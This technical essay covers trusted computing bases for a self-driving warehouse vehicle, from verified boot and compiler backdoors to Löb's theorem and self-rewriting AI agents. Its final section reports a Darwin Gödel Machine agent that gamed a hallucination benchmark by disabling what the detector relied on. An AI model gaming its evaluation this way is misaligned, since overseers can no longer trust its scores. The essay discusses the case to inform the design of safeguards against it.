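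A legitimate update also changes the secret, which would make data sealed under the old secret unreadable. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* handles this by deriving sealing secrets separately from reporting secrets. The sealing secret can depend on who signed the code, which stays the same across updates. According to the profile, such sealing works well only with verified boot, since a signer's identity proves nothing unless an earlier stage checked the signature.

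OpenTitan provides both verified boot and DICE certificates. Its ROM checks a second stage called ROM_EXT, which the organisation that set up the chip can update. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's code. At first the hardware allows only the ROM's own code to execute, and the ROM makes the next region executable only after the signature check passes. The guarantee ends at the owner's first program, which for the vehicle is the loader for the kernel and core. The builder has to continue the chain from there.

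Caliptra is a block that manufacturers build into larger chips. NCC Group (2023), which audited the design for Microsoft, describes it as the internal root of trust for measurement and identity. In a basic installation, a separate root of trust on the same chip boots in parallel and sends measurements to Caliptra, as slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) show. The second generation adds a subsystem that manufacturers can use to build a complete root of trust.

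| Design | Refuses unapproved code | Reports what ran | Left to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | No | Yes | An honest first stage, and any refusal |
| DICE | No | Yes, through keys that depend on the code | Signature checks |
| OpenTitan | Yes, up to the owner's first program | Yes | The owner's later stages |
| Caliptra | Yes, for its own firmware; more with the subsystem | Yes | Connecting it to the rest of the chip |

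The vehicle needs a design that blocks unapproved code from running, because a report could come too late to prevent a collision. With OpenTitan or Caliptra, an assessor can also read the design of the permanent stage, but the published files do not prove that a factory built a particular chip from them.

### Thompson's compiler attack

A boot chain protects whatever program the builder signs. In 2020 attackers broke into the build system of the software company SolarWinds and replaced a source file while the system was compiling a product. The company signed the result, so it passed every signature check, and up to 18,000 customers received it.

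Ken Thompson described a more persistent version in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Applied to the vehicle, it has four steps:

1. The attacker edits the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the decision module, it leaves out the braking command.
2. A second edit makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both edits whenever it compiles itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source with a clean compiler and installs the resulting binary.
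4. The attacker restores the original source.

From then on, the source of both programs is clean, but the installed compiler produces a dangerous decision module. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the old binary inserts the edits into the new one. In 2009, a virus called Induc used a related trick. It altered a library in the Delphi programming system so that every program compiled with the altered copy carried the virus.

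A proof that extends to machine code, as seL4's does on some processors, catches incorrect compilation of the core. But the theorem prover is a compiled program too, and a corrupted compiler could have altered it. Checking an exported proof with a second checker, built by an unrelated compiler, makes such an attack much harder.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The test uses the compiler's source *s*, the suspect binary *A* and a different compiler *T*. The notation *C*(*s*) means the binary that compiler *C* produces from *s*.

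1. Confirm that *A*(*s*) = *A*, so the suspect compiler reproduces itself.
2. Compute *X* = *T*(*s*). *X* differs from *A* in its machine code, because *T* translates differently. But it came from the same source, so it should behave as an honest *A* would.
3. Compute *Y* = *X*(*s*) and compare *Y* with *A*, byte by byte.

If *A* matches *s*, *X* and *A* produce the same output from the same input, so *Y* = *X*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) = *A*. If *A* contains edits that are missing from *s*, *Y* lacks them and the comparison fails.

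The test assumes that *T* compiles *s* correctly. *T* may have bugs elsewhere and may even be malicious, as long as it doesn't insert the same edits as *A*. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in a matching way. The compilation must also be deterministic, since a time stamp in the output would make the comparison fail. The computer that runs the test must be free of tampering. Wheeler used the method to check the widely used compiler GCC, with Intel's compiler as *T*.

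A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source. If someone put a malicious edit in the source, the test still passes, and a person has to find the edit by reading the source.

Builders can use a simpler, related technique for the core, the reproducible build. Several people compile the same source on separate computers, and the signer approves the result only if all copies are identical. This would have exposed the SolarWinds change unless the attackers had also reached the other computers. It doesn't expose a Thompson attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler.

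### Building a compiler from 357 bytes

Another approach starts from a very small program instead of a large binary compiler. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which distributes free software, announced that it could build its compilers starting from hex0, a 357-byte program that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from text and writes the corresponding bytes. A person can check every byte of hex0 against an annotated listing in an afternoon.

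Programmers use hex0 to build a version that supports labels, and use that to build a simple assembler. Further steps produce a compiler for part of C, then a small C compiler, an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. People can read the source at every step. Guix previously started from about 250 megabytes of prebuilt programs, which nobody could inspect in the same way.

Besides the 357 bytes, the TCB of this process includes the Linux kernel on which the steps run, a build program that already exists in binary form, and the processor. A kernel could recognise the small compiler and alter its output. Other projects are trying to remove the operating system from the early steps, but they still have to trust the processor. A compiler built this way also makes a good *T* for Wheeler's test, because it shares so little history with the suspect compiler.

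### Flaws in permanent code

Neither attackers nor the owner can change code in ROM, so a flaw in it cannot be patched. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple chips used in phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. The code for restoring a broken phone over USB kept using a block of memory after releasing it, which let an attacker with a cable run their own program before the first signature check.

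A later boot stage had the same flaw, but Apple could update that stage and fixed it in 2018. According to axi0mX, studying that fix led to the discovery of the flaw in the ROM. Apple corrected the ROM in newer chips, but hundreds of millions of devices kept the old one. The damage was limited because an attacker has to have the phone in hand and the effect disappears at the next restart. A warehouse vehicle with such a ROM would need a lock on its service port for as long as it stayed in use.

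A flaw in replaceable firmware can also last for years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes an error in the code many servers use to boot over a network. Google's researchers exploited it in a laboratory to boot an unsigned operating system even though signature checking was on. A fix exists, but manufacturers are still releasing it model by model. The affected package had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023. A builder who makes the second stage replaceable also has to pay someone to maintain it.

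Some designs allow limited repairs to ROM. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a version of the chip that can store ROM patches in fuses. Space for patches is small, and each fuse can be written only once. Anyone who can write those fuses can change the supposedly permanent code, so the patch mechanism belongs in the TCB.

### The 2011 Secure Boot certificates

Keys can go out of date even when nobody finds a flaw in them. Secure Boot, the verified-boot system in most PCs, depends on a hierarchy of keys. The PC maker's platform key controls a second set of keys, and those control two lists, one of approved signers and one of blocked programs. Most PCs shipped with Microsoft certificates from 2011 in this hierarchy. Two of them expired in June 2026, and the one for the Windows boot program expired in October 2026.

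PCs without the replacement certificates from 2023 kept working, because the firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a boot program. Checking dates at that stage could stop a sound computer from starting if its clock battery were flat. But Microsoft signs new boot programs and block lists under the 2023 certificates, so a PC without those certificates can't accept either and stays exposed to any boot flaw discovered later.

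Replacing the certificates took years because PC makers had to cooperate: their platform keys have to authorise part of the change. Blocking the old certificate outright would also defeat attacks like BlackLotus, but it would stop old installation and recovery discs from booting. For the vehicle, the builder should install the next key at the factory and practise the changeover on a test vehicle while the first key still works.

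### Signature schemes fixed in silicon

Even a bug-free ROM can fail if someone breaks its signature scheme. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could compute the private key from the public key that accompanies every loader, then sign a different loader that the ROM would accept. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, called this risk "Trust-Now-Forge-Later", because the maker chooses at manufacture which keys the device will trust for its lifetime.

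On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography. It warned that algorithms in hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency wants owners to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, plan for replacing hardware, and buy systems with enough spare memory and processing power for later algorithms. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* adds that owners should re-sign firmware under new roots of trust and isolate systems they can't upgrade. The NSA's rules require ML-DSA-87 for signatures,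 and Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that they include a deadline of January 1, 2027.

The next day, NIST said it would publish a faster timetable for retiring vulnerable schemes but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The existing US deadline for signatures on the most important federal systems is the end of 2031, and Britain recommends finishing the whole migration by 2035. A vehicle bought in 2027 and used for 15 years would still be in use after both dates.

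ML-DSA, which relies on problems about structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), has also had new scrutiny. On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that at the sizes in NIST's standards the algorithm needs far more computation than attacks already known. The panel expects the algorithm to improve and recommends continuing the migration, choosing the highest security level that an application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

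The more urgent doubt concerns P-256 and doesn't involve quantum computers. An NSA press release, quoted in Schneier (2026), *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, says that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. It doesn't name the systems. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the agency's list of algorithms that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for larger curves. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, reports that a source told Schneier that P-256 was broken, without giving details.

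Some public mathematics supports the worry. In October, researchers in Bochum published an algorithm that finds elliptic-curve private keys on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, as Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports. They did not say how much computation breaking P-256 would take. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), sees no sign in these moves of a practical break today.

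The signature algorithm in a ROM is permanent, unlike a website's P-256 certificate, which can be replaced within a day. New ROMs therefore shouldn't rely on P-256 alone, whichever reading of the NSA's advice is right. OpenTitan's ROM requires a P-256 signature on all second-stage boot code, and also an ML-DSA-87 signature unless the maker disables that check in one-time-programmable memory. When both checks are active, an attacker has to break both schemes, so an assessor should confirm that the ML-DSA-87 check is active on the actual chip. The assessor should also confirm which schemes protect the owner's code, because OpenTitan lets owners use either or both.

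Hash-based signatures are another option for a ROM. Their security depends only on the strength of a hash function, which the ROM needs anyway. One such scheme, LMS, allows a fixed number of signatures per key, for example 1,024, and using any of its one-time keys twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A core that changes a few times a year will not use up 1,024 signatures, but the signing computer must keep a reliable record of which one-time keys it has used. Caliptra supports LMS, P-384 and ML-DSA keys.

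### A permanent first stage and a replaceable second

The usual compromise is to make the permanent stage as small as possible, so that it does little more than authenticate a second stage that the builder can replace. OpenTitan keeps its ROM simple for this reason and puts services such as changing the owner in ROM_EXT. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) advises keeping algorithms replaceable. This is possible throughout the second stage but not for the first signature check, so the choice of schemes for that check is especially important.

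Whoever controls enough of the signing keys can replace the core. If only the builder holds them, the owner depends on the builder's honesty and continued existence. If only the owner holds them, a warehouse manager who finds the vehicle too cautious can install a core that brakes later. Requiring both signatures prevents either party from replacing the core alone. Caliptra takes roughly this approach. According to slides from Hot Chips (2023), only the vendor writes its firmware, and the owner separately authorises it. OpenTitan instead gives the chip's creator control of the early boot stages and the owner control of the later ones. When the chip changes hands, the new owner must trust the creator but not any previous owner.

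Keys also leak through carelessness. In 2024 the security firm Binarly found that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a supplier's test key as their platform key. Its certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the matching private key had leaked.

How many people must sign is a choice between two risks. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss over the vehicle's life, all independent:

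| Signatures required | Thieves can sign a core | Nobody can sign a core |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring signatures from two of three keys is a sensible default, but keys stored in the same safe are not independent. The ROM can check both signatures. Alternatively, a signing device can wait for two people to approve and then produce a single signature, which keeps the ROM smaller but adds the device to the TCB.

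Revocation needs spare keys that the chip already recognises. OpenTitan has four key slots for each of its two signature schemes, and one-time programmable memory marks each slot as blank, provisioned or revoked. According to its documentation, marking a stolen key as invalid during manufacture protects only chips made afterwards. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* lists four revocation bits in Caliptra's fuses for elliptic-curve keys, four for ML-DSA keys and 32 for LMS keys.

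To revoke a key on a vehicle already in use, the builder should first install a second stage signed with a spare key, confirm that it starts, replace the backup copy too, and only then blow the fuse for the old key. Doing these steps in the wrong order may leave the vehicle with no program it will accept. The builder should also act quickly, because if any validly signed second stage can blow these fuses, a thief with one key could revoke the builder's other keys first. Requiring two signatures for a revocation prevents a thief with only one key from doing this.

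Updates can also fail without any attacker. OpenTitan stores two copies of the second stage, and if the signature check on the preferred one fails, the ROM tries the other. A signature check won't catch a correctly signed program that crashes, so the second stage should count failed starts of the core and return to the core's previous version after, say, three. The builder should update one vehicle before the other 199. In July 2024 a faulty data file from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and people had to repair many of them by hand. A faulty policy file could cause the same kind of failure in the vehicles.

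If both copies fail, the only way left to load a program is a recovery mode that accepts one over a cable. This mode has to work when everything else is broken, so part of it usually sits in the ROM, where checkm8 exploited a flaw. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification* lets the maker disable the ROM's own loading mode with a setting in one-time memory. That keeps attackers from reaching some code, but a vehicle with two bad copies may then need a new circuit board. If the vehicle stands still when its core doesn't start, replacing the board costs money but nobody is harmed. The builder of a machine in orbit, which nobody can reach with a cable, would have to keep the recovery mode and verify it as carefully as the signature check.

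## Whether the core can approve its own replacement

With signing keys, people make every decision to replace the core. A more ambitious design lets the system rewrite any part of itself, including the gate, once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. If this worked, the vehicle could get a faster or less restrictive gate without waiting for an engineer, and none of its software would have to be permanent.

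### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked this idea out in detail. A Gödel machine runs two programs. A solver does the useful work, such as controlling a robot, and a proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the machine's software, including the searcher. The machine starts with axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory;
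- the exact text of the initial software;
- whatever the designers know about the environment;
- the utility, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.

The software can contain a description of itself without circularity, because it is possible to write a program that prints its own text. The machine then looks for a rewrite as follows:

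1. The searcher runs many short programs that try to write proofs. They can extend a proof only through built-in instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or record the current contents of part of the memory as a theorem. As with the proof kernel in LCF, a bug in one of these programs can waste time but can't produce an invalid proof.
2. The same short program proposes a rewrite in the form of a piece of code called *switchprog*.
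3. An instruction called *check* tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has the form *u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(keep searching at time *t*), where *u* is the utility.
4. If time *t* has not yet passed, *check* waits for it and then hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher and *check* itself.

The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the searcher might find later. If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more than switching now, the theorem would be false. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

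Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose the machine earns the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial solver begins with a long calculation that earns nothing. A short proof shows that it should stop calculating and press the lever.

The initial searcher may be too slow to find harder proofs. It divides its time among the short programs according to probabilities set in advance, and Schmidhuber proves that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best of them would alone. But if that program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 equally likely ones, the factor is about 50²⁰, or 10³⁴. The machine could replace this searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the first rewrite with the initial searcher, which will be slow unless the designers guess well which programs to try first.

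Even *switchprog* can't alter the processor or hardware-reserved memory, such as the clock. Everything else can change, so the first rewrite depends entirely on the initial axioms and proof instructions. If a vehicle's axioms overstate how hard it can brake on an oily floor, the machine could correctly prove from them that a rewrite with a shorter stopping distance is an improvement. That rewrite might also remove the proof searcher, and with it the requirement to prove anything about later changes.

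The target theorem also concerns utility, not safety. If a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses 100, a rewrite that adds 200 deliveries and one collision qualifies as an improvement. A builder who wants to rule out collisions has to express that requirement in the utility, and the machine then needs proofs about people and forklifts as well as code.

### Trying to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, built a virtual machine (a program that executes other programs) called Sleight to run a Gödel machine. A program running in Sleight can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the record of its unfinished function calls. Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink about the project's progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013).

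By then Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program on a desktop computer has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. The problem of proofs remained. The team was still writing down the rules by which Sleight executes code in a form that a program inside Sleight could use. These rules correspond to Schmidhuber's hardware axioms. Automated theorem provers normally rely on their data staying fixed, but in a Gödel machine that data includes the prover's own changing state. Steunebrink also named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle.

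A program in Sleight can easily cripple itself but can't crash the virtual machine. Sleight is therefore a fixed core for the programs it runs, although it enforces very little. Steunebrink doubted that anyone could start a Gödel machine and just wait for results, and expected that people would have to test and correct such systems as they grew.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Let *S* be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, and let □φ stand for "*S* proves φ". Suppose that *S* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, and that a program can list the axioms of *S*. Then *S* can express statements about its own proofs, because proofs are strings of symbols, which arithmetic can encode as numbers.

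Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that such a system can't prove its own consistency. In symbols, *S* doesn't prove ¬□(0 = 1).

Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

If *S* proves □φ → φ, then *S* proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ means "if *S* proves φ, then φ is true". One might expect *S* to prove this for every φ, but according to Löb it does so only for those φ that it can prove anyway. The argument runs as follows:

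1. Suppose *S* proves □φ → φ.
2. A standard construction gives a sentence ψ that *S* can prove equivalent to "if *S* proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
3. If *S* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It can verify the proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well, and from these two it proves φ. All of this reasoning can take place inside *S*, so *S* proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining steps 1 and 3, *S* proves □ψ → φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so *S* proves ψ, and therefore □ψ. By step 4, *S* proves φ.

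Gödel's theorem follows if φ is "0 = 1". □φ → φ then means that *S* is consistent, so *S* can prove its consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for programs that approve their own successors. Suppose the vehicle's gate accepts a planner *p* only with a proof in *S* that *p* is safe. Somebody proposes a new gate that checks proofs in the same system but runs faster. A natural requirement, here called the truth rule, is that the old gate needs a proof in *S* of this statement:

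For every planner *p*, if the new gate accepts *p*, then *p* is safe.

Reading the new gate's code establishes only that if it accepts *p*, then □(*p* is safe). To get from there to "*p* is safe", *S* has to prove

□(*p* is safe) → *p* is safe

for every *p*. By Löb's theorem, *S* would then prove that every planner is safe, including one that drives at full speed into the nearest shelf. *S* can presumably also prove that this planner is unsafe, so *S* would be inconsistent. A gate that uses a consistent system therefore can't approve the new gate under the truth rule, and it couldn't approve an exact copy of itself either.

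Giving the new gate a stronger proof system doesn't help. If *S*′ proves everything *S* proves, then a proof in *S* that *S*′ is always right would also prove that *S* is always right, which Löb's theorem rules out.

Real gates limit the length of the proofs they accept, so *S* could in principle check every possible proof up to the limit and confirm that none leads to an unsafe planner. But a limit of one megabyte leaves about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings to examine, so this direct method is infeasible.

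Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse a program that takes a proposed action only if it has a proof that the action is at least as good as a default. They find the same obstacle when the action is to install a successor that works the same way. They argue that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines, whose default is to keep searching. A Gödel machine can't prove its own axioms consistent. If the axioms were inconsistent, the searcher could prove anything and might happen to install the best possible program. The machine can't rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any switch strictly better than continuing to search.

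Schmidhuber's lever example is an exception. Switching at once yields the maximum reward from that moment on, while continuing to search would delay pressing the lever, even if the search succeeded quickly. The proof works because it limits the reward any successor could get, and few realistic tasks have such an obvious limit.

### The procrastination paradox

One attempted repair is to give *S* an extra axiom for each φ, stating that if *S* proves φ, then φ is true. Logicians can write a system that refers to itself this way, but Löb's theorem shows that it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a story to show what could go wrong in practice.

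A program's only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and pressing is the default. Doing nothing leaves the program unchanged and in the same situation one step later. With the extra axioms, it can reason as follows. If it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Whatever it proves is true, so the button gets pressed in both cases, and doing nothing now is acceptable. The program can repeat this argument at every later step, so it never presses the button.

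Without those axioms, the program can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button by default. The obstacle that prevents this mistake also blocks harmless replacements, so a repair has to allow those replacements while still preventing the mistake.

### Weaker logics and restricted claims

A gate can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let *S*₀ be ordinary set theory, let *S*₁ be *S*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *S*₀ proves is true, let *S*₂ add the same axioms about *S*₁, and so on. A gate that uses *S*₇ can approve one that uses *S*₆, and so on down to *S*₀, which allows only seven replacements. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfying for a system that should improve itself indefinitely. The limit is less of a problem for a vehicle, because three replacements a year for 15 years require only *S*₄₅. The usual argument that all these systems are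 consistent relies on a single assumption beyond ordinary set theory.

Fallenstein and Soares find another repair more promising. There is an endless series of sound systems in which each system can prove that the next one is right, but only about claims that something holds at every step, where a program can check each step. "The vehicle is never moving when it touches something" is such a claim if the model of the warehouse is computable, but "the button eventually gets pressed" is not. The restriction therefore suits safety properties much better than open-ended goals.

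Others have tried replacing proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier probabilistic system that avoided the Löbian obstacle ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

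### Keeping one proof system

The obstacle doesn't arise for most updates. A proof that a planner never commands a speed above 2 metres per second is about the planner's instructions, not about what *S* can prove, so the gate can accept any number of such planners without a proof that *S* is consistent.

A replacement gate can also get around the obstacle if the builder asks for less. Under what could be called the proof rule, the old gate needs a proof in *S* of this statement:

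For every planner *p*, if the new gate accepts *p*, then *S* proves that *p* is safe.

Reading the new gate's code already establishes this statement. The statement does not include the claim that *S* is right, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a proof of it. The builder decides once, before the vehicle leaves the factory, that *S* is right, and every later gate relies on that decision. *S* must be sound as well as consistent, because a consistent but unsound system could prove that a proof exists when there is none.

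The new gate cannot accept a planner that has no proof in *S*. It can check proofs faster, or accept short hints instead of full proofs, so it may accept planners whose full proofs would have exceeded the old gate's limits. Appel's version of proof-carrying code similarly accepts new typing rules only if they are proved in its underlying logic.

### Milawa

Milawa is a theorem prover that puts the proof rule into practice. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes its kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp, of which the first 800 define a simple proof checker. A command called *switch* replaces this checker with another. The user must first prove the new checker's fidelity, which means that if it accepts a proof of a formula, there is a proof of the same formula that the original checker would accept.

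For example, the original checker has no rule for turning "*A* or *B*" into "*B* or *A*". Each time, a proof must introduce "not *A*, or *A*" and use another rule to combine it with "*A* or *B*". The second checker accepts the swap as a single step, because the user has proved once that the longer derivation always works. It has 26 such shortcuts. The later checkers add more powerful ones, and the eleventh is effectively a full theorem prover that accepts whole strategies as single steps.

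Davis and Myreen measured the benefit on one moderately difficult proof. Size is the number of memory pairs that the proof occupies.

| Checker | Size of the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too large to build (more than 25 GB of memory) | – |
| 2 | 8,289 million | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 million | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 million | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 million | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 million | 2.7 minutes |

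The full series of replacements required 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes of proof files. Checking them took five days on a Lisp system that Davis and Myreen built for the purpose.

Milawa's logic and the code that carries out *switch* never change. The current checker checks the next fidelity claim, but the claim always refers to the original checker, so the standard can't drift from one replacement to the next. The kernel also has to make sure that the program it will run matches the definition in the proof, so it doesn't let users redefine its functions.

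The fidelity claim doesn't require the new checker to be useful. A checker that rejects everything satisfies the claim, but a kernel that installed one could never accept another proof. A vehicle with this kind of gate would therefore need a second requirement, such as that the new checker accept a list of known good planners.

Davis and Myreen also proved the kernel correct, using a different prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that the Lisp system's 8,200 machine instructions run the kernel correctly. Milawa and the Lisp system together took about four person-years. During the proof, they found two minor bugs in the kernel, neither of which seemed to allow a false theorem. Many people had read the kernel carefully without catching either bug, and both appeared in the text of Davis's dissertation.

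The result still depends on HOL4 and the software beneath it, the model of the processor and the processor itself, the operating system, and the definitions in the theorem. It also depends on about 400 lines of unverified C and assembly that start the Lisp system. HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound without violating Gödel's theorem because HOL4's logic is stronger, but the proof does not establish that HOL4 itself is sound.

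### HOL and CakeML

HOL4 and HOL Light both use higher-order logic (HOL), so verifying HOL Light in HOL4 comes close to having a system verify itself. In 2006 John Harrison came as close to this as Gödel's theorem allows, with two proofs about HOL Light's kernel. One proved ordinary HOL consistent using HOL with an added axiom, and the other used ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity. According to Davis and Myreen, Harrison's model left out the part of the kernel that adds definitions and didn't cover the system that runs the code.

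The CakeML project, which developed a programming language with a verified compiler, filled both gaps. In *CakeML*, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues proved that the language's interactive system prints only results that the language's definition allows. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, from the same project, describes a copy of HOL Light built on CakeML. The main theorem covers everything down to the machine code and states that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic.

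The Candle team worked in HOL4, so by Gödel's theorem they couldn't prove HOL consistent without an extra assumption. Their definition of "valid" relies on such an assumption, which mathematicians routinely accept, that a suitable universe of sets exists.

Candle's theorem covers only what the kernel sends through one special output channel. A user's program can print text to the ordinary output that looks like a theorem, so a gate built on Candle would have to read only the special channel. A short C function connects this channel to the outside world, and users can edit that function before building the program. The function, the C compiler and the operating system therefore belong to the gate's trusted computing base.

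CakeML can also run new code inside a verified program, which a self-replacing core needs to do. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, Sewell, Myreen and colleagues added a command that compiles and runs new code while a program is running, and extended the compiler's verification to cover it. The old and new code can call each other and share data. This shows that a system can run new code without breaking the proof about that system. The proof rule would still have to establish whether the new code is a good gate.

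### Choosing who approves a new gate

| What approves the new gate | What the builder has to trust |
|---|---|
| A permanent checker, under the proof rule | The first checker, its proof system and the specification |
| A gate with a stronger logic, under the truth rule | The first gate, the specification and the extra axioms |
| People who sign | Their judgement and the security of their keys |

For most builders, a stronger logic is the least attractive choice. It adds axioms to the TCB, and a new gate could qualify under the proof rule without those axioms if it checks proofs in the original system.

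Under the proof rule, a soundness bug in the gate's checker could allow a single false proof to replace the gate with one that accepts everything. A permanent gate doesn't have this risk. The builder can keep the original checker and later recheck what its successors accepted, but only after expanding those proofs into the original form. For Milawa's test proof, the expansion needed more memory than Davis and Myreen had.

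The warehouse vehicle doesn't need a faster checker, so there is no good reason to take this risk. Its builder should prevent the vehicle from changing the checker and let people replace it with signed updates. Milawa's approach is easier to justify for a system that has to check thousands of large proofs a day.

People are also the only ones who can correct a wrong specification, but the proof rule can reduce their work. When an update should only make the gate faster or stricter, the signers can require a proof that the new gate accepts nothing without a proof in *S*. They then mainly have to read that statement instead of the new code. An update that relaxes the specification can't have such a proof, so it needs the most careful human review.

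## Fixed cores for AI agents that rewrite themselves

The program that writes the vehicle's new planners could be an AI agent, which is a language model with the prompts, tools and other code that let it read files, run commands and edit programs. Researchers have built such agents that also rewrite their own prompts and code. Nobody can prove that an edited prompt is an improvement, so these agents rely on test scores, and their safety depends heavily on who controls the tests.

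### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that the original Gödel machine required with benchmark results. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run shell commands and edit files, and then repeats this loop:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
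2. A language model reads the parent's logs from the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks from the benchmark.
5. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a bad version sometimes leads to a good one. The best agent's lineage included two such drops in score. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real repair tasks from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other things, the agents gave themselves a more precise editing tool and learned to try several solutions and choose the best. One run took about two weeks.

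Step 5 is a very permissive gate that checks only whether the new agent can still edit code. The agent's score then affects how often it becomes a parent. For safety, the team relied on isolated containers, time limits and people who watched the runs.

In a side experiment, the team used the same loop to reduce hallucinations (false statements by the model). One agent got a good score by disabling something in its own code that the hallucination detector relied on. As with EURISKO's rule H59, the change corrupted the input to the scoring code, which was itself intact. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and which can evaluate and halt the rest. That part would also have to collect its own data, since a protected detector is of little use if it reads logs the agent can edit.

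### What Hyperagents leaves fixed

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't change the human-written procedure that proposes the next feature. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
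|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools for the task | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for proposing changes | Fixed | Editable |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Benchmark and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

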